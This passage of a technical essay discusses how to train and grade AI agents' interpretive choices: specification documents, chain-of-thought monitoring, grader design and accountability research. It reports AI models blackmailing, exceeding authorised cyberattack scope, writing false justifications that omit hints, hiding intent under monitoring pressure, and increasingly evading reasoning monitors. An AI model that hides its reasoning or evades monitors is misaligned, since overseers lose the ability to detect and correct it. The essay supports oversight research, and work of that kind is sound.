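OpenAI's documents cover why the AI system avoided the alternative action, so a lack of reasons doesn't explain its result. A more likely cause is the lack of examples after the documents, because Li and colleagues also found that documents alone achieved far less than documents followed by examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, followed only by generic chat data.

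That leaves the reinforcement learning as a likely cause. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but their training tasks were about avoiding harm, whereas OpenAI's were about solving problems. OpenAI describes its results as early and lists documents about a model's specification among the options it hasn't tried.

### When a few examples contradict the reasons

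Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business to test how easily later training can undo the effect of the documents. The model's task is to assign crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about qualifications and fairness, and another describes dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. After training the model on one set, the researchers trained it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same crew, then tested it on cases where they lead to different crews.

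GLM-4.5-Air's choices depended on which documents it had been trained on. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents, these figures fell to 13% and 46%.

The formula makes this less surprising. The 8,028 ambiguous examples each multiply the odds by 1, so only the other 164 change them. Even if each of those were only 10% more probable under the profit rule than under the charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of the profit rule by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million.

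The agentic results were more robust. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the agentic examples, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had been trained on the documents, compared with 65% if it hadn't.

This makes the labelling of judgement calls especially important. If annotators always settle one type of ambiguous request by their own preference, even a small number of their examples could outweigh a carefully explained specification. The developer might not notice the problem by asking the model about its rules, because the charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

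The kind of training also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned another model on the ambiguous task, having read about the charter raised the rate at which it followed the charter by 34 points. With reinforcement learning and no private reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, which fits OpenAI's experience. When a version reasoned privately, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

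Explanations also don't fully replace demonstrations. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. A developer should therefore include examples of every interpretive rule that matters, even if the specification explains them all well.

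### Writing explained examples for interpretive choices

None of these experiments tested whether explained examples reduce misreadings, but they suggest how to write the examples. First, the examples need to be varied. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Nothing in the dataset distinguished "ask when the request is unclear" from "always ask".

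The researchers now look for such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features, which the researchers merge and then count across a larger sample. For interpretive choices, a developer could count how many examples show the model asking a question, deleting something or choosing the more cautious reading. If one of these appears in nearly every example, the dataset needs examples where a careful reader would act differently.

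The folder dataset should therefore include all three rows of the first table, each with its reason. For sample_data, the agent might write, "The notes say a script rebuilds this folder, so I can delete it." For old_scans, it might write, "The name suggests this is out of date, but there is no other copy, so I'll ask first." The reason should come before the action, because a model that learns to act first and explain afterwards can't use the explanation to decide what to do.

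Judgement calls need more care, because if the agent responds to "clean up" by deleting the files in every example, the model may learn that keeping them is a mistake. The explanation should include the other defensible reading and the detail that decided the choice, such as the mention of a release. A matching example could leave out the release, add a note that another team still uses the files, and have the agent keep them.

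## Deciding which reasoning the grader may see

A developer who wants to score a model's reasons for an interpretive choice has to decide which text the grader will read. Rewarding good private reasoning can make it less informative, so the developer may do better to score something else, even though private reasoning seems the obvious candidate because the model writes it before it acts.

### Four options

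| The grader reads | What it reveals | What scoring it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Evidence of how the model chose, including doubts and rejected readings | Reasoning that looks good to the grader |
| Stated reasons | The case the model makes for its choice | Better arguments, whether or not they guided the choice |
| A short record of the clause and reading relied on | Which text the model claims to have used, and how it read it | Records that fit the text and the command log |
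| No reasoning | Only the action and its result | Any reasoning, sound or not, that leads to a rewarded action |

A short record is a form that the agent fills in before it acts. In the test folder case, the careful agent might write:

- **Clause:** Delete a file only if the project can restore it.
- **Reading:** A documented restore script is enough.
- **Evidence:** The project notes describe a script that rebuilds old_fixtures.

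A grader can check the record's clause against the specification and its evidence against the notes, then judge whether the reading is defensible. The record doesn't show whether the agent considered keeping the files or weighed the consequences of a mistake. The agent also has to write the record as part of its output, because if another model extracted it from the private reasoning, scoring it would indirectly reward that reasoning.

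Private reasoning is mainly useful as evidence of what determined the agent's choice. Stated reasons and records are justifications, like the reasons a Canadian official gives for a decision. A grader can check whether they support the choice without knowing the agent's private reasoning.

### The argument against rewarding private reasoning

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Private reasoning is useful evidence because nothing rewards it for looking good.
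2. Scoring it rewards it for looking good.
3. Scoring it therefore weakens the evidence.

There is good evidence that a model's private reasoning is useful for detecting misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a more advanced model during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also consider such monitoring promising, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

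Private reasoning can also help distinguish a misreading from disobedience. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its authorised scope in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the model often recognised the scope in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway, which its actions alone would not have shown. But the behaviour became much less common when the researchers said that anything not listed was out of scope, so the original wording may have left some room for interpretation.

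We can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

strength = P(cites the notes | relied on the notes) / P(cites the notes | went by the name)

Suppose careful agents always cite the project notes and guessing agents cite them 20% of the time. The strength is then 5, so a citation multiplies the odds that the agent relied on the notes rather than guessed by five. If training raises the guessing agents' rate to 95%, the strength falls to 1.05 and the grader learns almost nothing from a citation.

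OpenAI found that strong pressure on private reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent without eliminating the misbehaviour. The monitor that applied the pressure saw only the reasoning, so a grader that also sees the command log might do less harm. But for interpretive choices, the log often doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

The company recommends against strong pressure on private reasoning. It accepts that light pressure can make models more capable and better aligned, but it urges extreme caution because developers will struggle to tell when a model has started to hide its intent.

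### Does every reasoning score weaken the evidence?

The argument assumes that a score on private reasoning rewards reasoning for looking good, but a score can reward something else. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information. With Z for the reasoning and A for the output,

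I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reward needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular grader. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved for all three. The reward also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

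This is an exception to the argument, but it doesn't score how well the agent interprets. "The folder is called old, so I'll delete it" predicts the deletion as well as a careful argument does. The reward could help a developer find out that an agent guesses, but another part of training would have to discourage guessing.

Accidental scoring of reasoning provides some evidence about weaker pressure. OpenAI found that graders had seen private reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, and investigated whether this did any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the company's findings. The affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the company's overall measure of monitorability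 (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) stayed fairly constant.

The review calls this moderately strong evidence that the accident did no important damage, but the evidence can't rule out rare effects. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalised it only in those episodes. They would make up 15 in every million training episodes (the review mistakenly gives ten times as many). The overall measure might not change, but frontier training runs are so large that the model could still learn to stop mentioning the aim.

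Admissions such as "I haven't checked the notes" could disappear in the same way. A developer who scores private reasoning lightly should therefore count these admissions before and after training, as well as track an average.

### Output scores affect reasoning too

Hiding a model's private reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it from being distorted by training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, shows that scoring outputs alone can also make a model's reasoning less likely to reveal bad behaviour to a monitor. This is plausible because rewarding an action also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The paper's two mitigations together gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training.

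So it is only approximately true that nothing rewards private reasoning for looking good. Outcome rewards can also leave the reasoning with little influence on the answer, as Yu and colleagues found with their puzzles. Both problems make unscored reasoning less reliable, but neither is a reason to score it directly, since that would add more pressure to look good.

Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that the effects of output scores matter more than the small amount of accidental scoring of private reasoning at OpenAI. It also worries that new models can inherit uninformative reasoning when developers fine-tune them on older models' outputs. It concludes that critics shouldn't focus too much on preventing direct training on private reasoning, because preventing it may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

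### How faithful is written reasoning?

A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint about the answer in a test question and see whether the model mentions it. Anthropic tested two models this way in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications that left out the hint.

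The word "old" in a folder's name could work like one of these hints, determining the agent's choice without appearing in its reasoning.

But reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still be faithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in a 2026 paper that a hint can influence a model's written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that results also depend on which classifier researchers use. The 25% and 39% are therefore not estimates of how much of the reasoning is faithful.

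The distinction matters for interpretive choices because careful readers rarely list everything that influenced them. An agent may consider the coming release without mentioning it, so a grader that required a full list of influences would penalise sound reasoning. A better test than looking for a mention is to change the notes or the folder's name and see whether the agent's choice changes.

A model's stated reasons are further removed from its choice than its private reasoning is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how private reasoning and visible answers diverge in open-weight models. A developer who scores only the visible explanation should not assume that it matches the private reasoning.

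### When the agent's account misleads the grader

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a grader less accurate. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. Exame reports that the grader missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw GPT-6 Astra's full private reasoning.

OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline, so there is reason to be cautious about the exact figures. OpenAI temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and it warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

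OpenAI found the opposite in 2025, when access to the reasoning helped GPT-4o catch cheating. Exame also mentions tests presented at the ICML conference in which reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. The results may differ because reasoning helps when the agent openly states its plan and harms when it gives a plausible justification, but the AISI comparison doesn't test this.

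A grader of interpretive choices is especially vulnerable to this problem because it must decide whether a justification is good enough. A sensible precaution is to have one grader judge the action from the command log before a second grader reads the reasons. If the second grader is more lenient, a person should check whether the reasons contain evidence the first grader lacked or are merely persuasive.

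### What laboratories do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers document the risks of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one of the post's guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reproduces OpenAI's heading for this guideline, "Prevent training on chain-of-thought." OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and expects them to change.

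Following such a rule takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. OpenAI found similar accidents in its own training with an automated system that detects when graders had access to private reasoning, and any developer with the same policy probably needs a similar system.

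Meanwhile, models are getting better at controlling their private reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability was lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express gives the results of a test of whether a model could follow instructions to alter its own reasoning, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

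| Model | Followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But in its summary of the next release, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

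Factors other than scoring private reasoning may also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes let a model do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over the reasoning it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants all frontier laboratories to publish how the quality of their base models relates to what those models can do without written reasoning.

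Astra's architecture has caused particular concern because it reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

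OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Its overview of Astra adds that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

A model's greater control over its private reasoning makes that reasoning less useful as evidence and also less suitable for scoring, because a model that can change its reasoning on request can presumably also learn to write what a grader rewards. This is a reason not to score private reasoning, even if developers could be said to lose little by scoring it as it becomes less informative.

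### Filtering examples or scoring stated reasons

A developer may be able to get much of the benefit of reasoning scores at less risk by using them to filter training examples. Deliberative alignment, for example, uses the reasoning to select examples, then hides it from the judge during reinforcement learning. A filter usually applies once, whereas reinforcement learning applies its score throughout training.

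To see why this matters in a simplified case, suppose half of an agent's decisions come from careful reasoning and half from guesses based on the folder's name. As before, careful traces always cite the notes and guessing traces cite them 20% of the time. A judge keeps 90% of the traces that cite the notes and 10% of those that don't. The agent then learns to produce careful and guessing traces in the proportions the judge kept.

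| Times applied | Decisions made by guessing | Guesses that cite the notes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 22% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 17% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 17% | 99% | 1.01 |

The first filtering pass brings most of the reduction in guessing, but even that pass greatly weakens the evidence. Further passes mainly remove easily recognised guesses. They can't reduce guessing below about 17% because the judge treats guesses that cite the notes as careful decisions.

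The developer can reduce this drawback by keeping an example only if changing the project notes changes the agent's choice. If this test keeps 90% of careful decisions and 10% of guesses, regardless of how the agent words them, guessing falls to 10% and the strength of the evidence stays at 5. Testing a dataset of 500 examples with 20 runs each would take 10,000 runs, which is far more practical than testing every response during reinforcement learning.

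Any fine-tuning on private reasoning also carries some risk. OpenAI's finding about model-generated data applies to filtered examples, since a model usually writes them. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's review suggests that imitating reasoning may also teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even when the examples come from a model that is easy to monitor. The reader guesses that this matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning.

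Scoring stated reasons avoids directly rewarding private reasoning. The best evidence for this approach is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct mostly by having Claude imitate better-reasoned answers, not by rewarding them. No one has tested whether rewarding stated reasons or short records would improve interpretive choices.

It is also unclear how much such a reward would affect private reasoning. Stated reasons and records are part of the output, so the ICLR paper's warning about output scores applies to them. Rewarding persuasive justifications might put more pressure on private reasoning than checking whether a folder still exists. Records may be safer than full explanations because they leave less room for persuasion and a grader can check most of their contents, but this is also untested.

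A developer who tries either option should set aside some private reasoning for people to read and keep it out of any reward. This should include traces from ordinary use, because models may recognise a test. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions analysed. If the agent's records start to cite the notes while its private reasoning still relies on the folder's name, the reward has improved the records without changing the choice.

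## Testing which score separates the two kinds of case

Whichever text the grader reads, the developer should measure whether reading it helps by running several graders on the same labelled traces and counting how often each one misses a misreading or penalises a judgement call.

### Building matched pairs

Ordinary transcripts are a poor test because bad readings and unwelcome actions tend to occur together, so a grader that looks only at actions can seem to detect bad readings. Matched pairs remove this overlap. Some pairs have the same instruction and action, but the reasoning is sound in one trace and unsound in the other. Other pairs have equally sound reasoning but different actions.

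Suppose the developer in the test folder case wanted to keep old_fixtures. Four traces supply all the pairs:

| Reading | Deletes old_fixtures | Keeps old_fixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible (judgement call) | "The release doesn't need it, and a script can rebuild it." | "Tidying the folder needn't mean deleting data that the tests load." |
| Takes "the release" to mean releasing disk space (misreading) | "It is the largest subfolder." | "Deleting the temporary files frees enough space." |

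A good grader gives similar scores to the two traces in a row and very different scores to the two in a column.

The bottom row is for readings that no careful reader could defend. An agent that deletes the subfolder because of the word "old" has a weak reason, but it doesn't belong in that row because the deletion is still defensible. The developer should group such cases separately and check how often each grader marks down the reasoning.

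The test then has four steps:

1. **Collect the traces.** Take about 100 instructions from real use, each with at least two defensible readings, and find or write four traces for each.
2. **Match the writing.** Keep the traces similar in length and polish. If one trace in a pair is real and the other is edited, a grader might tell them apart by style, so edit both.
3. **Label them.** A panel decides from the text and context whether each trace is a misreading or a judgement call. The panel shouldn't know what the developer wanted or whether the deletion lost data, because outcomes bias people even when they try to ignore them. No one should label both traces in a pair.
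4. **Run the graders.** Give the same grading model the action and result, the reasoning alone, and then both, in separate runs.

### Two error rates

The developer calculates two rates for each grader:

misreadings caught = misreadings penalised / all misreadings

judgement calls wrongly punished = judgement calls penalised / all judgement calls

These figures are illustrative. Suppose the set has 100 traces in each of the four cells. The behaviour-only grader penalises every deletion, because the developer wanted to keep the subfolder. The reasoning-only grader rates the reasons as sound in 90% of judgement calls and 20% of misreadings, whatever the action.

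| The grader penalises a trace if | Misreadings caught | Judgement calls wrongly punished |
|---|---|---|
| The action is unwelcome | 50% | 50% |
| The reasoning looks unsound | 80% | 10% |
| Both are true | 40% | 5% |
| Either is true | 90% | 55% |

The design of the set guarantees the result in the first row. Half of the misreadings and half of the judgement calls end in deletion, so any grader that scores only the action penalises the same share of each. The matched set is good for testing whether a grader can use the reasoning, but it is unfair to behaviour scores, because in ordinary use misreadings probably lead to unwelcome actions more often than judgement calls do.

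The developer should also run the graders on an unmatched sample. Suppose it contains 100 misreadings, 80% of which end in an unwelcome action, and 900 judgement calls, 40% of which do. Suppose also that the reasons look sound as often as before, whether or not the action is unwelcome.

| The grader penalises a trace if | Misreadings caught | Judgement calls wrongly punished | Share of penalties deserved |
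|---|---|---|---|
| The action is unwelcome | 80 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 18% |
| The reasoning looks unsound | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% |
| Both are true | 64 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 64% |

Judgement calls are so common in this sample that a grader that wrongly penalises only 10% of them still penalises more judgement calls than misreadings. If the grader must see both signs of a misreading before it penalises, most penalties are deserved, but it misses 16 more misreadings. A developer who worries most about discouraging defensible choices should still require both signs.

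With 200 misreadings in the matched set, a catch rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between graders are weak evidence that one is better.

### Repeating the test after training

A reasoning grader can do well on this test and then become useless once a developer trains a model against it. Suppose that half of the traces that delete old_fixtures are judgement calls and half are misreadings. The action is the same in all of them, so seeing it leaves the probability of a judgement call at 50%. Seeing sound-looking reasons raises it:

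0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

Now suppose that training teaches the model to write sound-looking reasons for 80% of its misreadings instead of 20%. The same calculation gives

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53

The reasoning is now almost useless for telling the two kinds of case apart. The reasoning-only grader catches 20% of misreadings instead of 80%, and still wrongly punishes 10% of judgement calls. In the unmatched sample, the behaviour-only grader still catches 80% of misreadings and wrongly punishes 40% of judgement calls, so it now separates the two groups better than the reasoning-only grader. The ranking of the graders before training can therefore reverse.

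To detect this, the developer needs to run the graders on new traces from the trained model, because the original traces come from before the training. People can't label the new traces just by reading them, since a misreading with good reasons would look like a judgement call and the grader would appear to work as well as before.

The developer can instead audit a sample as before, this time changing a fact that matters only under the bad reading, such as which subfolder is largest. If the agent is run again and deletes the new largest subfolder instead of old_fixtures, it probably acted on the disk-space reading, whatever it wrote. People still decide which readings are defensible, but the repeated runs show which one the agent used.

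### How judges change when they see the reasoning

The closest experiment on models is in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). Ten models judged whether answers to factual and maths questions were correct, both with and without the reasoning that led to each answer. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 116 correctly. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers, which the table converts into separate shares of the wrong answers and the right answers.

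| Judge | Wrong answers caught, answer only | Wrong answers caught, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning made the weakest judge accept far too many wrong answers. It helped the two strongest judges catch wrong answers, but it also made them reject many more right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because most of the answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same error rates would give 81% accuracy without the reasoning and 74% with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 would still improve, from 73% to 76%. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a rise in rejected right answers, which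 is the error that matters for judgement calls.

Some of those rejections might be reasonable in a test of interpretive choices, because a reasoning score is supposed to penalise faulty reasoning. The judges had to decide only whether the answer was right, so rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning counted as a mistake. Tu and colleagues also had the judges give their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them less accurate.

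The judges also reacted to how well the reasoning flowed. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers normally, but only 18.4% when the researchers put four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning, and 39.2% when they put them at the end. The matched traces therefore need similar polish. A developer could also add an irrelevant remark to some of the sound traces and check that their scores barely change.

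*Gaming the Judge* (2026) is closer to the matched-pair design because it rewrote agents' reasoning while keeping their actions the same. The rewriting alone changed the judges' verdicts.

A grader that sees only the reasoning will miss failures where the model reasons its way to the right answer but then gives a wrong one. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers pressured Qwen3-32B to abandon its answers. On one set of questions, its reasoning had still reached the right answer in 50.7% of the cases where it first gave in. An agent could similarly conclude that it should keep old_fixtures and then delete it, so the reasoning-only grader is useful mainly as a comparison.

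*Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon, reports that a panel of open-weight models found defects in reasoning more accurately than single frontier models, at 8% to 16% of the cost. The matched-pair test could include such a panel as another grader.

None of these studies used instructions with several defensible readings, so none directly tests which score best separates misreadings from judgement calls.

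### People who answer for their process or their results

Psychologists have studied a related question by comparing people who expect to explain how they reached a decision (process accountability) with people who expect to answer for its result (outcome accountability). The experiments test how each expectation affects the person deciding, not how well a judge can tell a misreading from a judgement call. They are therefore more relevant to what a model learns from a score than to how accurate the score is.

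Early laboratory work, including the studies in Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, mostly favoured process accountability. In one of the best-known studies, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Process accountability didn't make their judgements more accurate overall. It improved calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched how often they were right) in one experiment and discrimination (how well they told cases apart) in another. Participants who had to explain their process also used irrelevant information more often.

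Another well-known result has not held up. Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) found that people were less likely to keep investing in a losing project when they expected others to evaluate their decision process instead of the outcome. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat the study, first following the original procedure as closely as they could, then using a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt and records it as failed.

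Where process accountability did better, the design of the experiments may be part of the reason. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of. This tends to make people think broadly, because they have to prepare for any objection. In real organisations, employees usually know the approved procedure and can follow it. Participants in the process groups also often expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel more respected than people who were only offered a bonus for good results.

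The first of these problems matters more for training models. A model scored thousands of times with the same rubric has effectively learned what its evaluator approves of, so it resembles the employee more than the laboratory participant. Tetlock made a similar point about people in an interview with Beck (2017), saying that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make them think more self-critically.

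The benefits also seem to depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information contributes separately, but not in tasks where the pieces interact. Interpretation often involves such interactions. For example, a note about a restore script matters much more if there is no other copy of the files.

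*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) compared people who had to justify their judgements with people who didn't. In both experiments, participants learned to use four features of a cartoon bug, such as leg length, to estimate how toxic it was. Those in the justification group had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

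| Task | People | Average error, with justification | Average error, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features interact | 144 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Features add up | 110 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The estimates ran from 0 to 50, and the differences were small enough that the statistical tests favoured no effect. The first experiment also had a group that broke its estimates down by feature, and that group's average error was 5.7. Everyone earned money for accuracy, so the justification group was also accountable for outcomes. Explaining only 20 judgements may also have been too little to change how people thought.

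The researchers also found that the quality of people's explanations was almost unrelated to how accurate those people were by the end of training, with correlations of −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. They measured quality mainly by how much information an explanation contained, much as a rubric that rewards coverage would. A grader that checks whether the information supports the choice might do better, but they didn't test one.

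*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments and found no clear overall difference between outcome and process accountability (−0.09 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03). Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in complex tasks, and process accountability by 0.96 in simple ones.

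These averages deserve little weight. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and only three of the experiments used simple tasks. The analysis leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their paper lacked the necessary figures. The data also seem to contain an error. The paper gives a total of 1,080 participants, but the group sizes it lists add up to 1,362, and two unrelated experiments have the same numbers, 207 and 215.

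The most realistic experiment favours judging people on outcomes, at least for accuracy. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Over ten months, they could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The process group answered for how well they used forecasting guidelines. The outcome group received the same guidelines but answered only for their accuracy.

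People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability made people better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts. People held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group. This is the closest human parallel to combining a behaviour score with a reasoning score.

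The tournament suited outcome accountability better than interpretive choices often do, because every question eventually had a clear answer and luck could even out over dozens of forecasts. Luck can't even out when a model trains on an ambiguous prompt with one fixed target.
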